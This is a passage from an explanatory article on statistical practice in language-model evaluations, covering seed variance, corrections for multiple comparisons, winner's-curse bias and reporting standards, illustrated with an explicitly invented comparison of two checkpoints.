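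Across reruns with new seeds, A's average over the 400 problems should have a standard deviation of √(0.08/400), or 1.4 points. The ten passes give a rough check on this. A much larger spread suggests that many items share a source of noise, such as a common seed or a tool that failed during one pass.

The spread between passes is a poor main estimate of answer noise. In a simulation by Wang with 100 items and five passes, it was about 500 times as variable as the estimate from item-level results. The spread between passes also leaves out item noise.

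Sampling again with new seeds doesn't test whether the training change that produced A would work again. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found significant differences more often than chance would produce on the NQ benchmark, and less often on HellaSwag. The team can claim that checkpoint A is better than checkpoint B, but to claim that the new training method is better, it should train several checkpoints with each method.

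### Testing many models

The analysis so far assumes that A was the only candidate. If A was instead the best of ten new checkpoints, each compared with B, its p-value of 0.007 would exceed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005. Planning for ten comparisons raises the minimum detectable effect from 3.0 to 3.9 points.

Holm's method, available in *evalci*, also limits the chance of any false positive to 5% but is more powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* also includes the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This method suits a first screening, when the team will test the promising checkpoints again.

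The correction must cover every comparison the team made, including those it doesn't report. In some cases, though, pairing matters more than the correction. The paper on *evalci* reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. The analysis had to be unpaired because item-level results weren't public. By Wang's rule, pairing would halve the variance, putting those three gaps at 3.1 to 3.4 standard errors. All three would then probably be significant after the same correction.

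A correction for multiple comparisons doesn't stop the winner's lead from being overestimated. If ten checkpoints were equally good and every pair had a standard error of 1.07 points, the top scorer would still appear about 1.2 points better than the average. Testing on fresh problems removes this bias, but collecting more answers to the same problems would remove only part of it, because the winner may also have been lucky in which problems were chosen.

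Kaplan took this precaution after a preliminary test of seven behaviours, writing new questions for the two that showed the clearest changes. With the new questions, the estimated drop in aligned answers after harmful training shrank from about 18 points to 12 on one of the two behaviours.

### What to publish

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and clusters, each model's standard error, the paired difference with its confidence interval, and the correlation between the models' scores. A full report of the invented comparison would also include the variance components and the details needed to repeat it.

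| Entry | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Claim | Average score on problems of this kind |
| Items and clusters | 400 problems from 400 separate sources |
| Answers | 10 per problem and model, averaged by problem, none missing |
| Scores (standard errors) | A 65.4% (2.0), B 62.5% (2.0) |
| Paired difference | 2.9 points (1.07), 95% interval 0.8 to 5.0 |
| Correlation between item means | 0.85 |
| Variance components | σ_b² = 0.15 and σ_w² = 0.08 for each model, ω² = 0.03 |
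| Minimum detectable effect | 3.0 points at 80% power |
| Looks and comparisons | One planned analysis of one pair |
| Settings | Prompt, temperature, answer limit, model and software versions, seed rule |

Readers can also use the components for other analyses. Someone interested only in these 400 problems can leave out ω² and get a standard error of 0.63 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 4.1. Someone planning a similar comparison with three answers per problem can calculate a minimum detectable effect of 4.0 points.

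The item-level scores are even more useful. Wang asks leaderboards to release them, ideally with several answers per question, so that outsiders can estimate the components and compare any pair of models. For the invented evaluation, this means a file of 8,000 rows, each with a problem identifier, model name, answer number, seed and score.
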